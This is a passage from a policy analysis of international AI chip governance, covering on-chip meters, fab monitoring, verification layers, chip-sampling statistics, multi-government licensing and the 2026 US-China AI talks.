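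The two closing dates are only scenarios, and Ansari does not calculate them from forecasts of fab capacity. His figure of four years for the features to spread also looks too long if growth continues at its recent pace of 2.5 times a year. Coverage would then reach 90% two and a half years after every new chip had the feature, between the end of 2030 and mid-2033. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, reaching 90% would take nearly six years, and the programme would finish between early 2034 and the second half of 2036. The outcome therefore depends at least as much on demand for AI chips as on where companies build fabs.

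Many of the new fabs are in Arizona, where American jurisdiction is strongest, and this is a good answer to the general claim that dispersal weakens control. It does not answer Ansari's main worry, that chipmaking will spread beyond a small group of allied democracies, because building fabs in Arizona does not slow SMIC. The Arizona fabs would also strengthen a domestic mandate only if Congress passed one.

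A bigger weakness in Ansari's argument is that concentration outside China gives the United States no power to put meters in Chinese chips. He considers these features most useful for verifying international treaties, and such a treaty would need Beijing's consent whether China made 4% of the world's AI chips or 40%. It is already too late to mandate meters in Chinese chips without that consent, but the United States could still mandate them in American designs well after 2032 if Nvidia and its American competitors kept their lead.

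Distributed training and more efficient methods could also make a mandate less useful, even if every chip complied. For now, though, the largest data centres are easy to find. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database of 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors could visit those sites wherever the chips were made, if the host governments allowed it.

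Rushing to use American leverage could also shorten how long it lasts. Farrell and Newman report that when Washington cut the Chinese company ZTE off from American suppliers in 2018, Beijing began to rethink its reliance on foreign chips. Clayton and his colleagues used language models to analyse what companies told investors, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by spending more on their own research. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls also speed up a rival's innovation, while very loose ones let smuggling continue.

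## Agreements among several chipmaking states

Only Beijing could require meters in Huawei's chips, and neither Beijing nor Washington would want to limit its own AI developers without proof that the other was doing the same. An agreement would therefore have to let each country check chips that its rival designed, made and still owns.

### What each side would have to check

Inspectors would need to confirm three things:

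- Each country has declared every fab that can make AI chips.
- The declared fabs made only as many chips as they reported.
- The chips contain the agreed governance feature and no hidden circuit that gets around it.

A perfect meter would achieve little if a secret fab were making chips without one.

How accurate the count has to be depends on what the agreement forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes strict limits. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and forbid anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

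If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 29 days, so inspectors would have to notice if even 1,000 chips went missing. With a limit of 10²⁶, the same cluster would need about eight years, and inspectors could tolerate a larger error in their count.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

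Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under safeguards, which are accounting and inspections run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Belfield's proposal, a new international agency would set rules for developing the most advanced AI models and check that countries followed them. Members would not sell large numbers of advanced AI chips to a country that failed the check.

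Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique ID, and companies record every transfer in a register. Reports from just six companies would be enough to start: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. The last recorded holder of a missing chip becomes responsible for it. Auditors make random checks everywhere from fabs to data centres.
3. Members require features such as location checks, networking limits and expiring licences in new chips.
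4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Belfield argues that the threat in the last phase would remain effective because chips go out of date within a few years, which makes them hard to stockpile.

The third phase assumes that members make all of the newest AI chips. Belfield thought in 2024 that the active participation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would be enough for this. China would probably stay outside the agency, because it is hostile to American chip controls and Western countries fear spying.

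The plan therefore suits countries that have to import their chips, such as the United Arab Emirates, better than it suits China. Belfield points out that China could still use it to buy advanced chips again if it accepted the checks. That offer matters a lot while Huawei is short of memory, but it will matter less as Chinese production improves.

### Finding fabs and counting their output

Advanced fabs are few and hard to hide. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen fabs that made chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists several ways to monitor them, and the table adds each method's likely blind spots.

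| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | New construction; signs that a site has closed | What a working fab is making |
| Electricity use | Whether a fab is running | Which chips are on the wafers |
| Equipment records | How many key machines a country has bought | Machines made at home or bought before the records began |
| Inspections | Wafer counts, masks and chip designs | Anything that happens between visits |

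Ansari rates monitoring of fab construction and restrictions on equipment as usable now, and broader production controls as near-term.

Equipment records would work best for fabs that use EUV, because ASML sells and services every EUV machine. They would work less well for SMIC's older machines, some of which Chinese toolmakers may soon be able to replace. If the MATCH Act ended ASML's servicing of Chinese fabs, foreigners would also lose one of their few regular chances to see inside those fabs.

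Inspectors would still have to count the chips, and a fab could hide good ones by overstating how many failed. Suppose SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for Huawei's Ascend 950, with 140 dies on each wafer and a true yield of 35%. Each wafer produces 49 good dies. If SMIC reported a yield of 30%, it would declare only 42 and could hide seven per wafer. Over a year, the hidden dies would be enough for 210,000 two-die processors.

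To prevent this, inspectors would have to watch the testing and see the faulty dies destroyed. They could also compare the number of processors with the supply of high-bandwidth memory, though that would miss Huawei's 950PR, which does not use it.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes combining a worldwide chip register with limits on production. Such limits would give fabs a stronger reason to understate their output, much as Japan's price floors gave chipmakers a reason to misreport their costs.

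### Six ways to check how chips are used

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they also have to know what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, describe six largely independent "layers" of verification:

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the chip | The chip signs records of the work it has done | Inspectors may not trust the company that made it |
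| Network taps | Separate devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chip |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other readings with the work that the owner declared | The readings are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report violations | A violator may involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie successfully |
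| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily confirm the findings |

Features in the chip would give the clearest view of its activity, because the other layers provide only indirect evidence from outside. The most ambitious version is a chip that blocks forbidden work, for example by combining signed records with a licence circuit. In theory, this would solve the problem of secret data centres, since their chips would not work.

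But the lock exists only in chips made with it. Inspectors would first have to find every fab to be sure that no new chips lacked the lock, and they might also have to track down older clusters. Baker and colleagues expect this search to depend on satellite images, informants and intelligence, so the lock cannot fully replace those methods.

They also call the security problems of on-chip verification "severe" and "unsolved". Chip companies tend to put speed ahead of security, and the owner controls the building where the chip runs. Even products designed to be secure have a poor record. In 2020 researchers, including a graduate student, broke a certified Intel security module with a laptop. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, so the chips may have to be replaced. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

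Baker and colleagues outline possible solutions to these problems and allow that existing features might be secure enough. In the meantime, separate devices would avoid the worst problems, because engineers can attach some of them to existing chips and design them purely for security. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start even sooner.

Scher and Thiergart similarly find that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras in data centres immediately, while most other methods need years of research. One version of a guarantee processor might take less than two years to design and test before engineers added it to existing chips. Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for missing technology. A government could therefore have an agreement soon, but it would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

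They would also rather track chips, which all come through a narrow supply chain, than search for secret data centres. Distributed training could let many small sites work as one, and each would be harder to spot than a large one.

### Chips from a rival's fab

An American inspector examining a Huawei Ascend chip would have reason to distrust the companies that designed and made it. Huawei could have designed a meter that stops counting when it receives a secret signal, or SMIC could have added a circuit that bypasses the meter. Huawei could also understate the chip's speed so that inspectors would underestimate how much work it could do. Chinese inspectors would have the same worries about Nvidia and TSMC, and might also fear a hidden off switch.

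Hardware security research often assumes that the factory might cheat but the designer is honest. If the designer might cheat too, inspectors have to check that the finished chip matches its layout, that the layout matches the design, and that the design contains no back door. They also need to control the keys that sign firmware, since the designer could otherwise replace safe firmware with a malicious version.

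To check the circuit, a laboratory strips the chip one layer at a time and photographs each layer with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The process destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If a fraction p of the chips has been altered and inspectors fully examine n chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

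If 1% of a country's chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, however many chips the country owns. If only 0.1% are altered, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. At $40,000 each, 300 of Nvidia's B300s would cost $12 million, excluding laboratory work, which is a small sum compared with the price of a large data centre.

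However, the examination has to cover every layer of each chip. Baker and colleagues suggest saving time by examining a different layer in each of many copies of a chip, which works if every copy has the same alteration. But if only 1% of chips are altered, and only in one of 100 layers, examining one random layer in each of 300 chips would find the alteration just 3% of the time.

Sampling also doesn't cover chips that the owner never declared, because inspectors cannot pick them. And it would show a rival exactly how the chip works. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may matter less than it seems, because thieves have reportedly already taken many AI chip designs, though Nvidia and Huawei might still worry about exposing theirs.

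Altering just a few chips would be risky for the fab, which would need separate masks for them. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that changing a design normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. Each person who knew about the change could become a whistleblower.

### Licences that several governments approve

Some proposals would require several governments to approve a large training run before a chip could start it, so that no single government could use licences to shut down another's data centres. Ansari rates this as speculative. Nobody has built a prototype, or settled who would hold the keys or what the chip should do if one government failed to answer.

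The number of approvals required determines who has a veto. If five governments hold keys and a licence needs all five signatures, any one of them can block it. If it needs only three, three governments must refuse to sign to block it. There is no such middle option when only the United States and China hold keys. If both have to sign, each can switch off the other's chips, and if one signature is enough, each can approve its own training runs without limit.

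To avoid this problem, Baker and colleagues propose that each country approve its own licences on a small, known set of its own chips, while the rival monitors all communication with those chips. The rival would see every licence but could not refuse any. Each country would also keep spare approval chips in secure places in case someone sabotaged the first set. This version would produce evidence of violations without letting either country shut off the other's chips, so it seems more realistic for two governments that distrust each other.

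### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors install seals and cameras that are easy to break but designed to show when someone has broken them. Ansari proposes the same standard for chips. A government's refusal to cooperate can itself count against it. An AI agreement could likewise treat an unexplained broken seal on a chip's enclosure as a violation, without proof of what the chip had computed.

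Inspectors would have to find evidence of a violation before the model was finished. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three days, so a monthly check of the seals might come too late. Reaching 10²⁶ would take more than nine months, which would leave time for several checks. Timing matters because a violator could copy the finished model and hide it more easily than a physical object such as stolen uranium.

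Uranium is also radioactive, so border detectors may find it, but chips give off no such signal. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than its own inspectors, so an AI agency would probably depend on American and Chinese intelligence too.

Punishing a violation would be harder. The IAEA can report a country to the United Nations Security Council, but the United States and China both have vetoes there. If either broke an AI agreement, the other's main response would be to stop complying as well. An agreement between them would work only as long as both preferred mutual limits over a race.

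### Objections to an agreement

The most basic objection is that chips are the wrong thing to control. Ansari reports Mueller's argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require control over computers in general. This goes too far at present, because the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips. The argument will become more convincing if distributed training keeps improving and methods keep getting more efficient. A treaty could lower its limits in response, but inspectors would then have to monitor many more sites.

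Companies may also resist inspections. Belfield notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. TSMC's recipes for its newest processes are at least as valuable, and a fab inspection could expose them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by checking only wafer counts, masks and test results, though this would make cheating easier.

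Whistleblowers and interviews may become less useful as AI does more of the research. OpenAI credited 287 people, not counting Microsoft's staff, with contributing to GPT-4, its leading model in 2023. A secret project that used AI agents for most of its research would need fewer people, so fewer could reveal it. Baker and colleagues point out that it would still need people to build and maintain the data centre.

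Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues write that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist, and Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that it exists for theirs.

### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

President Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and discussed AI, but their May talks in Beijing ended with nothing signed (Stan 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September they agreed in Washington to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to hold a separate dialogue on AI (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* 2026).

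The dialogue's agenda covered AI models, not chips. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to share methods for testing models. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety measures. The leaders also agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side explained how this would work.

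None of these reported commitments covers fabs, chip counts or inspections. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of rented chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. The two governments could start modestly by also using the incident channel to tell each other about new fabs. Each would still have to decide whether to let the other's inspectors into its fabs.
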